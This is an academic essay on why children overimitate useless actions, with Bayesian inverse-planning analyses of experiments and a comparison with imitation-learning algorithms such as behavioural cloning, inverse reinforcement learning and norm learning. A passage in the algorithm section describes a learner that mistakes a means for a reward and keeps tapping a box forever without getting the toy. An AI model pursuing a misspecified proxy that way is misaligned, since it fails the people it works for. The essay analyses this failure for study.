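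The children seem to have weighed the convention against the harm, which counts against the idea that they copy automatically. But this doesn't show whether they cared about the convention for its own sake, because a child who copies to be liked also has a good reason not to break other people's things.

In other experiments, children lose rewards by copying useless steps. Zhao, Fong, Whiten and Nielsen (2024) showed four- to six-year-olds how to put tokens into a tube to earn stickers, using extra actions that reduced how many stickers they could earn. Children copied the extra actions and gave up stickers when the actions looked like a ritual, but otherwise ignored them and earned as many stickers as possible. This is difficult to explain if children copy only because they lose little by it, and their different responses to the two sequences fit the ritual stance.

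In a related study (2025), the same researchers used marshmallows and craft sticks and told children that the goal was either to build a tower or to collect marshmallows. Children copied the stacking closely in both cases. Those building a tower gave up marshmallows for it, while those collecting marshmallows stacked first and then found their own ways to get more. In terms of the schema, both groups kept A, but the second group changed B to get a better E, which suggests that children can follow a custom and still improve on the method.

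Children may sacrifice less in such experiments than it seems. In a 2023 study by Nielsen and others, children copied an adult and missed out on a larger reward. But children who had to work out the task by trial and error did no better, so copying had not left the first group much worse off than working on their own would have. To show a real sacrifice, researchers need to know that the child could have found the better method and understood that it was better.

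### Copying first and choosing later

Schleihauf and Hoehl's dual-process account combines the causal and social explanations by distinguishing blanket from reflective copying. On this account, blanket copying should be more likely when a child is under time pressure or has a lot to think about. Rules and feelings about the other person should matter only once the child reflects, which she does when an action obviously can't affect the box or when she has learned a shorter way.

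If this is right, children should at first copy even someone they have good reason to dislike. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested this prediction in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* with 61 children aged about five. Each child sat colouring pictures with three adults. One adult proudly showed her picture to the others, and another tore it up and threw it in the bin. The third comforted the first adult and gave her a new picture.

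The child then watched either the kind or the unkind adult get a marble out of a transparent box, using the four useless steps from the earlier marble experiments. After the child's turn, the other adult showed the short way, and the child had another turn. The adults left the room during both of the child's turns. Another 28 children who used the box without seeing a demonstration performed an average of 0.6 useless steps.

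The researchers predicted that children would at first copy the useless steps equally whether the kind or the unkind adult had shown them, but that after seeing the short way, they would keep more of the steps if they had learned them from the kind adult. The results partly matched this prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first turn. On the second turn, only children who had learned the long way from the kind adult still performed significantly more useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration.

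However, the direct comparison between the groups does not support the prediction. After seeing the short way, children who saw the kind adult first went from an average of 2.14 useless steps to 1.21, while those who saw the unkind adult first went from 1.61 to 0.97. The gap between the groups should have grown, but if anything it shrank, from 0.53 steps to 0.24. The researchers acknowledge that the predicted interaction was not significant. Only one group remained significantly above the untaught children, but this doesn't show the predicted difference, because the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

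The individual steps tell a more complicated story. The table shows how many children performed each one on their first turn.

| Useless step | No demonstration | After the unkind adult | After the kind adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping | 0 of 28 | 4 of 33 | 6 of 28 |
| Pushing the lever | 14 of 28 | 19 of 33 | 16 of 28 |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0 of 28 | 8 of 33 | 15 of 28 |
| Pressing the button | 3 of 28 | 22 of 33 | 23 of 28 |

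Schleihauf and Hoehl emphasise that children copied the lever and button much more than the clapping and tapping, as their account predicts for steps that look as if they might work. But half of the children who saw no demonstration also pushed the lever. The demonstration raised this only to 57%, so most of the lever-pushing probably wasn't copying. It increased rod-tapping more, from 0% to 38%. The button is the only step that clearly fits blanket copying.

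The tapping results may support the account, even though the main comparison does not. Tapping a rod on your palm obviously can't move a marble, so children should think about whether to copy it, and their feelings about the adult should matter from the start. Fifteen of 28 children copied the tap from the kind adult, compared with eight of 33 from the unkind one. For the lever, the proportions were almost identical. The account predicts this difference between the two kinds of action, but the pattern comes from picking two of the four steps after seeing the results, and the button and the clapping fit it less well.

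## Can one model of inference explain both selective and faithful copying?

Schleihauf and Hoehl need two processes to explain why children sometimes copy everything and sometimes copy selectively. One process might be enough if children always try to work out why the adult did something. They would leave out an odd action when the adult's situation explains it, and copy it when the situation doesn't. The principle of rational action works roughly this way, but it only gives a yes or no answer to whether an action was the most efficient means available. A child who can't tell whether an action has a hidden advantage or follows a custom needs a way to weigh the two explanations.

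### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers run this process backwards. They see what somebody did and ask how likely it would have been under each goal the person might have had. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

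The last term is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before seeing the person act. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal, in this situation, would do what the person did. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability the observer should assign to the goal after seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to one.

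The likelihoods come from a noisily rational planner, who usually but not always picks the best action. If Q(*a*) is how good action *a* is for reaching the goal, minus the effort it takes, the planner chooses *a* with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(*a*)). When β is zero, the planner acts at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best action. The more wasteful an action would be for a given goal, the more it therefore counts against that goal.

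In their first experiment, 16 adults watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the adults rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle of the maze was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. When it was solid, a dot that went around it could have been heading for A or B. When there was a gap on the way to B, people who saw the dot go around thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through. Like the woman's free hands in the lamp experiment, the gap provides an alternative, and leaving it unused changes what observers can infer from the action.

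The best version of the model, in which goals occasionally change, correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. But a crude rule that used only the direction of the dot's last step reached 0.96. Their predictions were similar for most of the animations, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for inverse planning than it looks. Better evidence comes from animations in which the last step was ambiguous. People's ratings of these still depended on whether the dot had gone around the wall earlier, which the crude rule could not take into account.

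These were adults, but the idea draws heavily on research on infants. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), the same three researchers had already used an earlier version to account for infants' inferences. In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) later turned several looking-time experiments, including the one with the jump behind a screen, into animated tests for computer models. A program built on inverse planning did better on unfamiliar scenes than a neural network, though its designers had also given it knowledge of objects and physics. So inverse planning can produce the inferences that infants seem to make when they watch, but these results don't show whether it can explain what they copy.

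### The head touch in numbers

Suppose the infant has to choose among only three explanations for why the woman turned on the lamp with her head. She may have had no special reason to prefer her head, the head may work better, or using the head may be the conventional way to do it. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured what infants expect.

| Reason | Prior | Likelihood, hands free | Posterior, hands free | Likelihood, hands occupied | Posterior, hands occupied |
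|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special reason | 0.90 | 0.02 | 18% | 0.8 | 90% |
| The head works better | 0.05 | 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 | 5% |
| This is how it is done | 0.05 | 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 | 5% |

If the woman's hands are free and she has no special reason to use her head, she will almost always use a hand, so the likelihood of a head touch is 0.02. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.018 for no special reason and 0.04 for each of the other two reasons. These sum to 0.098, so the probability that she had no special reason is about 18%. The other two reasons, which both favour copying, share the remaining 82%.

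When the woman is holding the blanket, her head is the best thing she has left to light the lamp with, whatever her reasons. All three likelihoods are 0.8, so they cancel out and the priors don't change. The two reasons to copy still have only a 10% probability between them. The infant has learned nothing about whether the head is a good or bad way to light a lamp, because the woman was equally likely to use her head in every case.

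If infants' probability of copying equalled the probability they assigned to there being a reason to copy, 82% would copy after seeing an adult with free hands and 10% after seeing one whose hands were occupied by a blanket. The original study found 69% and 21%. This resemblance is not evidence for the model, because its inputs were invented and different inputs would have given different percentages.

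### The useless tap in numbers

Suppose a preschooler watches an adult tap a transparent box before opening it. The child can see that the tap touches nothing involved in opening the box, so she assigns a prior of only 0.005 to the hypothesis that tapping helps. The prior for a convention stays at 0.05, which leaves 0.945 for the hypothesis that the adult had no special reason to tap. Nothing forces the adult to tap, so the likelihoods are the same as in the free-hands case.

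| Reason for the tap | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special reason | 0.945 | 0.02 | 0.0189 | 30% |
| The tap works | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.0040 | 6% |
| This is how it is done | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 64% |

She should still think it 70% likely that there is some reason to copy, although she has almost ruled out a causal one. Seeing inside the box shows her that the tap is useless, but the tap is still just as odd, and most of the probability that the causal explanation loses goes to convention. With an opaque box and the priors from the lamp example, the figure would be 82%. The clear walls therefore greatly change why she copies but only modestly reduce how much she copies.

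That is the pattern Horner and Whiten found in children. The model can also produce the pattern they found in chimpanzees if the observer gives no weight to conventions. With priors of 0.95 and 0.05 for the opaque box, the probability that the useless step works is about 68%. With 0.995 and 0.005 for the clear box, it is about 17%. So the same calculation gives faithful copying in children and selective copying in chimpanzees, and only the prior on conventions has to differ between them.

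### Learning which steps matter

Invented priors can illustrate an argument but can't test it, because researchers don't know how strongly a four-year-old believes that pushing a bolt opens a box, and so can't say how much a rational four-year-old should copy. Buchsbaum and colleagues addressed this problem by supplying most of the children's evidence themselves.

They gave a toy that played music to 81 children, aged about three and a half to almost six, in three groups of 27. The experimenter said that she didn't know how it worked and suggested trying some things. She then performed five sequences of three actions, such as squishing, pulling and shaking the toy, and repeated each sequence once. She acted pleased when it played and disappointed when it didn't. The researchers triggered the music by remote control. The letters in the table stand for actions.

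| Group | Sequences with music | Sequences without music | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only B and C | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Children in the first group never saw B and C without A, so they couldn't tell whether A was needed, and most copied all three actions. Those in the second group saw the music follow B and C whatever action came before them. Seven of them did just B and C, although nobody had shown them those two actions alone. The third group watched the same sequences as the second, but the toy played every time. None of these children did only B and C, and eight did only C. The second group's short sequences therefore don't seem to come from confusion about so many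 different demonstrations.

This is a problem for automatic causal encoding. Every successful demonstration in the second group had three deliberate actions, so a child who automatically treated them all as necessary should have copied all three. Varied demonstrations seem to help children find which actions matter, but most overimitation experiments repeat the same sequence or show it only once.

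The researchers compared the children with a Bayesian model. Each hypothesis in it is a set of sequences that make the toy play, and its likelihood is one if it fits everything the child saw and zero if it doesn't. The priors depend on the length of the sequence. A sequence of *n* actions has this probability of being in the set:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × e^(−*b*(*n* − 2)))

Here *p* is the prior for a sequence of two actions, and *b* sets how strongly the child favours longer ones. The model fitted the children's behaviour best with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.4, which give a prior of about 31% to a sequence of three actions, 10% to two and 3% to one. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that children favour long sequences because they assume that adults don't usually waste effort. The same assumption gave infants in the lamp experiment a reason to ignore an action that the blanket had forced,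 but here it gives children a reason to copy more, because an adult who doesn't waste effort must need all three steps.

Finally, the model chooses each sequence in proportion to the probability it has assigned to that sequence. Working through the equations gives a 78% chance of copying the whole sequence in the first group and about 51% in the second. Excluding children who did something else, 87% and 59% copied it. The fit is worse for the third group, where the model gives a little over a one-in-four chance of doing only C, but half of the children did so. Across all three groups, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's behavior was 0.93.

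A good fit to these averages doesn't show that any one child weighs probabilities. Each child contributed only one sequence, because the toy played the first time the child did C and the trial ended there. Some children may have been sure that three actions were necessary, and others that two were. The model also explains almost nothing about the 25 children who did something else, since it mostly considers sequences the experimenter performed and the ways they ended. Some of those children were probably exploring, which was more common in the second and third groups, where it was harder to tell what worked.

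### Copying a teacher

In a second experiment, 27 other children saw the same sequences as the BC group. This time the experimenter said the toy was hers and she would show them how it worked. Fourteen children copied a whole successful sequence, none did only B and C, and 13 did something else.

To explain this, Buchsbaum and colleagues add a term for how the demonstrator chooses what to show:

P(*h* | *a*, *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*, *a*) × P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)

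In this formula, *h* is a hypothesis about how the toy works, *a* is what the demonstrator did and *e* is whether the toy played. If the demonstrator is only trying things out, she is as likely to try one sequence as another whichever hypothesis is true, so P(*a* | *h*) does not affect the inference. A teacher, however, chooses actions that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis. If a teacher knew that B and C were enough, she would probably have shown B and C alone. She kept adding a third action, which suggests that it matters.

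The model's predictions, made with the values of *p* and *b* from the first experiment, correlated at 0.99 with what the taught children did. Fitting a flexible model to one group and testing it on another is the right way to check it, but the correlation is not very informative here. All the children whose answers fell into the model's three types copied whole sequences, so a much worse prediction, such as 60% whole sequences, 30% pairs and 10% single actions, would still have correlated at about 0.92.

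The experiment is also weaker evidence that teaching increases overimitation than its authors suggest. The number of children who copied a whole sequence rose from 10 to 14, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 40% of the time. The only clear change was that none of the taught children used the short sequence. It is also odd that nearly half of the taught children did something they had not seen succeed. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching limits the hypotheses children consider, which helps them learn the lesson but makes them less likely to look beyond it. By that reasoning, the taught children should have explored less than the others.

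Every hypothesis in this model is about what makes the toy play, so the model can explain why a child copies an extra step that might work, but not why she copies one she can see does nothing. Buchsbaum and colleagues mention that repeated actions without an obvious physical effect might lead children to suspect a social purpose, such as a ritual or good manners, but they had not tested this. Their experiments therefore don't support the convention row in the table for the tap, which has most of the probability.

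*Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, a later preprint by Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, addresses the choice between causes and other reasons more directly. The researchers showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys two actions followed by a reward. They varied how plausible it was that an action had caused the reward and how deliberate the demonstrator seemed. The conclusion in the title fits the idea that children combine both kinds of evidence instead of relying on one.

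A demonstrator can also use an inefficient action to make her purpose clearer. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, imagine an actor playing a baby that wants a cupcake and not candy. The most direct step might lead towards both, so the actor takes a longer route that leads only to the cupcake. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise how two cartoon characters felt about each other when the researchers chose the movements for the audience's benefit. This complicates the lamp example, because a teacher may do something strange only to draw the infant's attention to the lamp. An infant who doesn't consider that possibility will mistake the strange action for a custom.

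### Do such models fit too easily?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour. If your neighbour wanders a little on her way home from work, you can always suppose that she wanted to pass each of the places she passed. Bayes' rule partly limits this, because a complicated set of goals has a lower prior and must explain the behaviour much better to compensate.

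Their third experiment tested whether people reason this way. Twenty-three adults watched a dot travel to its goal, sometimes with a detour, and judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. They expected another detour mainly when the first had been long, or when the dot had passed through the same place from several directions. A model that allowed for one stop on the way correlated at 0.96 with their judgements. The model that had done best in the maze with the three letters correlated at 0.54. It could explain any detour as a change of mind, so it did not predict that the dot would visit the same place again.

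Reassuringly, too much flexibility can make a model predict worse. But the researchers needed one version of the model for the first two experiments and another for the third. They suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen, and show that an ideal learner would have chosen the same version as the participants each time. This explanation is reasonable, but it adds another adjustable part to the model.

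A modeler has more freedom to choose the numbers with children, because nobody has measured the priors. In the marble experiment, five-year-olds dropped many useless steps after a friendly adult showed them the short way, but kept most of them after a stranger did. Suppose the model starts from the posteriors for the tap, which give a 64% probability of a convention. If somebody who knows the custom would skip the tap only 20% of the time, seeing her skip it cuts that probability to about 30%. If a stranger might not know the custom and would skip the tap 70% of the time, the probability stays at about 60%. These numbers fit the result. But if children had dropped more steps after watching the stranger, the modeler could have fit that too, by arguing that a stranger has no reason to be careless in front of a child and changing the 70% to 10%.

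The chimpanzee example has the same weakness. Setting the prior for conventions to zero describes the difference between chimpanzees and children without explaining it. To explain it, researchers would have to measure that prior in some other way, for example by testing whether chimpanzees expect members of a group to act alike.

### Predictions that could fail

Predictions that hold for a wide range of priors are better tests of the model, and one of these is about repetition. When the woman's hands are occupied, all three likelihoods are equal, so seeing the head touch again should not change the observer's beliefs. When her hands are free, each repetition should make a special reason more likely, provided that each touch is a separate choice rather than part of the same whim.

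Repeating the demonstration should matter most if infants start with stronger doubts that there is a reason to copy. The 5% priors in the lamp example are high, because a person could also use an elbow, a nose or a knee, and the infant can't expect each of these to be the custom. With priors of 0.5% for each reason to copy, one head touch with free hands would raise their combined probability to only 29%, but a second would raise it to 94%. In the toy-dog experiment, the groups did diverge mainly after the second demonstration, and in Gellén and Buttelmann's study, a second demonstration with occupied hands made almost no difference. But neither study set out to test this prediction, and the numbers are small.

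The model also predicts that a child should learn less from the odd actions of an adult who often does things for no reason, because such an adult has a low β. If the likelihood of a head touch without a special reason were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the probability of a reason to copy would fall from 82% to 31%. Children should therefore copy a muddled adult less than a careful one, even when both perform the same sequence and neither says "Oops". If children clearly noticed which adult was muddled but copied both equally, that would be evidence against the model.

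The most direct test would show preschoolers an adult who cannot avoid the unnecessary action. For example, her hand could be strapped to a stick that hits the lid of a clear box whenever she reaches for the door. The tap would then be equally likely under every reason, so the probability of a reason to copy would stay at its prior of 5.5% instead of rising to 70%. If one process explains copying in both infants and preschoolers, preschoolers should leave out this tap much as infants left out the head touch after seeing the blanket. If preschoolers copied the forced tap as often as the free one, inference about the adult's reasons could not be driving their overimitation.

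The model also predicts that people who can work out what others want should copy those who want the same things they do. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested this with 150 adults who collected coloured gems in a computer game. Two characters had shown which gems they preferred. When players couldn't see where the gems were, 63 of 72 followed the character that shared their preferences. Most also followed that character for gems whose value they didn't know.

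Other players chose between two new characters after seeing only which of the original two each one resembled. On the first attempt, 52 of 78 followed the better match, but on the second only 41 did, which is about what chance would produce. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suspect that some players were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. The study shows that adults can use such inferences. But its players earned money for points and had no custom to follow, so it doesn't show that children use them when they copy useless steps.

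### Results the model does not explain

The model doesn't predict several results from the infant experiments, including that few infants copied a woman who held her empty hands in the air and that most copied once they were used to the blanket. It covers what infants infer when a woman freely chooses to hit a cup with her elbow, but leaves out whether they can perform the action themselves.

The difficulty with preschoolers is that copying and objecting do not always increase together. If children copy the tap mainly because they think it is how things are done, anything that strengthens this belief should increase both. But naming a game made children object more when a puppet left out the useless step, without making them copy the step significantly more. Some of their copying may therefore have a reason missing from the table, such as wanting to be like the adult.

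The model needs a separate part for what the child wants, because wanting to be like someone isn't a belief about why she acted and adding another row would not capture it. Two children may both be 64% sure that tapping is the custom, but one taps because she cares about doing it properly while the other goes straight for the toy. A difference in motivation could also explain why school-age children copied a person in the room more than a video. They may have drawn the same conclusions from both but cared more about copying the person who was there.

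The model may need the same addition to explain why infants become less selective during their second year. Without it, the model can reproduce the change if the prior for a convention rises from 5% to 70% and the prior for no special reason falls to 25%. Children would then copy 99% of the time after seeing free hands and 75% after seeing occupied ones. But a two-year-old with that prior would expect people to light lamps with their heads before ever seeing anyone do it. It is more plausible that she has come to enjoy doing what other people do, whatever their reasons.

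## What would imitation-learning algorithms make of the same demonstrations?

Engineers choose a machine's goals, what it assumes about people and what it can observe. These choices determine what it would do after watching the woman with the blanket turn on the lamp with her head, or an adult tap a clear box before opening it. A robot whose only goal is to turn on the lamp or get the toy should press the lamp with its hand and skip the tap, but if people expect the tap, the robot should probably tap too.

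### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning copies actions without inferring a goal. A policy trained only on recordings of the woman in the blanket will touch the lamp with its head, and one trained only on recordings of the tapped box will tap the box, whatever the reason for either action.

Cloning can look selective, though. If other recordings show people without blankets pressing the lamp by hand, the policy may learn to use the head only when a blanket is in view. The infants in the original experiment did something harder. Most of those who saw the woman holding the blanket used only their hands, even though they had only seen her light the lamp with her head.

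A policy can also learn to respond to the wrong part of the scene, an error called causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Only the first network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver well, because the light and the braking occur together, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can't serve as a cue to start braking. The second network drives better with less information, because it has to learn to brake for what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

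An earlier experiment by Wang and others, set in a realistic video game, showed the same pattern. A policy given the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but when driving it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A robot's own last action can mislead it in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this problem. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator hit the bolt three times before moving it, so in a recording, two of the three hits are followed by another hit. A policy that always chose the most likely next action based only on its last one would never stop hitting the bolt.

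To find the right causes, de Haan and colleagues train a network that can act as if only a given subset of its inputs mattered. They then test the subsets by asking the expert what she would do or by letting the network act and adding up its rewards. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough. Asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games they tried, and they had not yet tested the method in realistic settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state instead, without asking the expert or using rewards, and also test their method on two simple control tasks.

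None of these remedies would stop the robot from tapping. They help identify what caused the adult's action, but the tap is useless because it doesn't help achieve the goal. If the adult taps whenever she sees a closed lid, a policy that does the same is responding to the correct cause.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning can handle the forced head touch well if the robot knows that the blanket keeps the woman from using her hands. A reward for turning on the light is then enough to explain why she used her head. The robot plans with that reward and uses its own free hand. But if its model of the scene leaves out the blanket, the robot must suppose either that the woman enjoys using her head or that she made a mistake.

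It can explain the tap in the same two ways, and which explanation it favors can depend on how often it sees the tap. Suppose each action costs one unit of reward, and the adult is a noisily rational planner with β = 1. If she wants only the toy, she will tap first about 27% of the time. If she also values a tap at three units, she will do so about 88% of the time. A learner whose prior makes such a taste 100 times less likely than its absence will attribute a single tap to noise. After it sees her tap each of five boxes, its posterior odds will be almost four to one in favor of the taste.

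Five taps in a row are poor evidence of random error, but the adult may be tapping out of habit or because of a false belief, rather than because she likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated mistakes mislead methods that treat people's errors as random.

Giving the tap a reward could go badly wrong, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their simplest example, an agent passes through an intermediate state with a small negative reward, then reaches a final state with a large positive one. After that, it has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is even slightly positive, the agent may stay there forever.

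The tap gives a similar example. Suppose a robot gets a new box about 100 steps after opening the last one. It gains 100 units for a toy and loses one for each tap, but it has mistakenly learned that each tap is worth five. By the robot's estimate, it earns about one unit per step if it taps and opens every box, and five if it keeps tapping the first box without opening it. If it keeps tapping, it actually loses one unit per step and never gets a toy.

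Learning rewards from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour is a common method, but it can lead an algorithm to treat a means as a goal. The algorithm assumes that people prefer the recording that contains more reward, but they may prefer one that leaves the robot in a good position for later. For example, someone might choose a clip that ends with the robot's hand on the lid because the robot can get the toy next. The algorithm then assigns reward to having a hand on the lid, as if that were the goal.

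The proof that a slight error is disastrous covers only the simple example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the real reward is rare and the mistaken reward is easy to repeat. If a robot could collect the tapping reward only once per box, it would waste a little time but still get the toy.

### Inverse constraint learning

A learner can also explain an odd action by supposing that something ruled out the ordinary one. The algorithm in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a reward function and a model of what is possible. It then adds a constraint that rules out as much as possible of the behaviour that was predicted but not demonstrated, without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. It repeats this step until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

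In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned from people crossing the empty floor that they prefer short routes. It correctly inferred from the detours that something was in the middle, though it also marked three clear squares as blocked. Twelve-month-olds seemed to make much the same inference when they saw a ball jump behind a screen.

Suppose that pressing the lamp by hand takes one unit of effort and using the head takes three. A noisily rational woman with free hands would use her head about 12% of the time, but she would always use it if her hands were unavailable. Ruling out hands therefore makes each head touch about eight times as likely, so given repeated head touches, the algorithm will tend to infer that constraint.

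The difficulty is that a constraint here can be a prohibition or a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. A robot driving another car on the same road would have to obey the speed limit, but its car might have a better engine. If the robot kept both constraints, it would accelerate more slowly than it could, and if it dropped both, it would break the speed limit.

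In the lamp demonstration, too, a learner that can't see the blanket infers that hands are ruled out, but not whether this applies to everyone or only to the woman. If the engineer includes the blanket in the model, it explains why she used her head. The learner would then infer a hidden constraint only when her hands were free. If it took that constraint for a rule, it would behave roughly as the infants did, using its own head only in that case.

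Constraints are less suited to the tap, because whether a person may lift the lid depends on what she did earlier. Scobee and Sastry leave rules about order to future work. An engineer could get around this by recording whether the lid has been tapped, so that the algorithm can consider a ban on lifting untapped lids. But the algorithm would reject the ban after a single demonstration without the tap, because every demonstration has to comply with it. Children who saw a puppet leave out a useless step often corrected the puppet instead.

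Random outcomes also make constraints harder to infer. Someone who keeps well away from a cliff edge may be obeying a sign or allowing for the chance of slipping. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to such cases by estimating the demonstrator's tolerance for risk as well as the constraints.

### Three adults with the same tap

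A more sophisticated learner might consider rewards, rules and false beliefs together, but it still couldn't use demonstrations with a closed box to tell them apart. Suppose the toy is worth ten units of reward and each action subtracts one. One adult enjoys tapping, which is worth two units to her. Another follows a rule that people must tap before they open a box, and breaking it subtracts two units for her. A third wrongly believes that an untapped lid stays stuck one time in five.

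| Adult | What she expects from opening directly | What she expects from tapping first |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys tapping | 9 | 10 |
| Follows a rule | 7 | 8 |
| Thinks the lid may stick | 7 | 8 |

For all three, tapping first is better by exactly one unit. If they always choose the better option, they will all tap every time. If they are noisily rational with β = 1, they will all tap 73% of the time, so even their lapses won't distinguish them. More recordings of closed boxes therefore can't help the learner tell them apart.

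An observer can tell the three adults' reasons for tapping apart by watching them in other situations. If the box is already open, only the adult who enjoys tapping will tap it. If someone shows all three that untapped lids always lift, only the adult who thought the lid might stick will stop tapping. The robot should copy the adult who taps to follow a rule if that rule also applies to robots, but it has no need to copy tapping done for enjoyment or from a mistaken belief.

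*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies mistaken demonstrators by inferring people's beliefs about how the world works from their behaviour. To recognise such a belief as false, a learner also needs to know what actually causes what. In Lansdell (2020), *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, a program watched a white square bounce between three buttons, one of which opened a door. The program then controlled a different square and had too little time to try every button. After about 200,000 practice rounds, it usually went to the correct button. The white square sometimes moved diagonally, which the program's square couldn't do, so the program had to learn what the button did rather than copy the movement. A learner with this ability could recognise that the lid opens without the tap.

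Even unlimited observation wouldn't reveal what a person wants because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, her behaviour also depends on how she turns her wants into actions. An adult who opens a box may want the toy and be good at getting it. Or she may want nothing and just happen to open boxes, or want to avoid the toy but always choose the worst way to avoid it. These descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because absurd descriptions can be among the simplest.

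This conclusion depends on how one measures simplicity, and the argument on that point is informal. But a learner clearly has to assume something about how people plan before it can work out what they want. The principle of rational action is one such assumption, and an engineer has to build it in.

### Demonstrators who teach

The learners so far assume that the demonstrator is just trying to get something done. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model someone who is trying to teach. She asks how an observer would interpret each possible demonstration and favours the ones that would lead the observer to the right answer:

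P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | demonstration)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently she picks the clearest demonstration. The numbers 2, 18 and 202, for instance, are better examples for teaching the idea of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets contain only even numbers.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal was enough to show this, but the second group still took a more revealing route more often, in an average of 1.8 out of three rounds compared with 1.1 for the first group.

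The second experiment used coloured tiles that either were safe or deducted points. People who only wanted to reach the end went there efficiently, while those who were teaching wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went in circles. The teachers revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for the others. An ordinary inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithm learned which tiles were safe more accurately from the teachers, although it did not take into account that they were teaching.

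This may have been easier because the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. It could learn that walking in circles on orange tiles was safe, but not that people enjoyed it. Without that restriction, it might have mistaken the teachers' signals for goals, much as it could mistake the tap for one.

An algorithm that can recognize teaching could avoid that mistake by treating the tap as part of the lesson. But the adult could be teaching a custom or just drawing attention to the lid. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that pauses, repetition and exaggeration have a special meaning when both people understand that one is demonstrating to the other. A robot would have to infer whether the adult wants it to copy the tap or just look at the lid. It would also need to detect when the lesson has started, because the same tap is much less informative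 when the adult is opening her own box.

### Learning a group's norms

Watching several people can also show which steps are customs. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each learner assumes that everyone else follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. When someone does something that isn't in their interest, the learner considers any rule that would explain it more likely.

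Seeing a second person tap is therefore very informative. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1% chance that a group has a tapping rule, that 90% of people would follow the rule if it existed, and that 5% would tap for their own reasons if it didn't. After the learner sees one person tap, the odds are still more than five to one against the rule. After a second person taps, they are about three to one in favour, provided the two people did not share a mistaken belief about the lid.

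Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their learners in a simulated world where agents collect apples and have to keep a river clean. One newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules, such as that cleaners must clean the river when it gets too dirty. The newcomer considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while trial-and-error learning methods have needed millions of steps.

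The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had accepted about 83% of the real rules, but only about 32% of the rules it accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. More observation made it accept more false rules as well as more true ones. Some of the false rules were harmless variations on real ones, such as a different threshold for how dirty the river could get. Others came from coincidence. The agents never moved around while the river was very dirty, because somebody always cleaned it first, so the newcomer concluded that moving around then was forbidden.

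The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. The newcomer was only about 40% confident that this duty existed, because it mistook people who were trying to follow a rule for people who had no such rule. Infants can apparently tell these cases apart when an adult fails to pull apart a toy.

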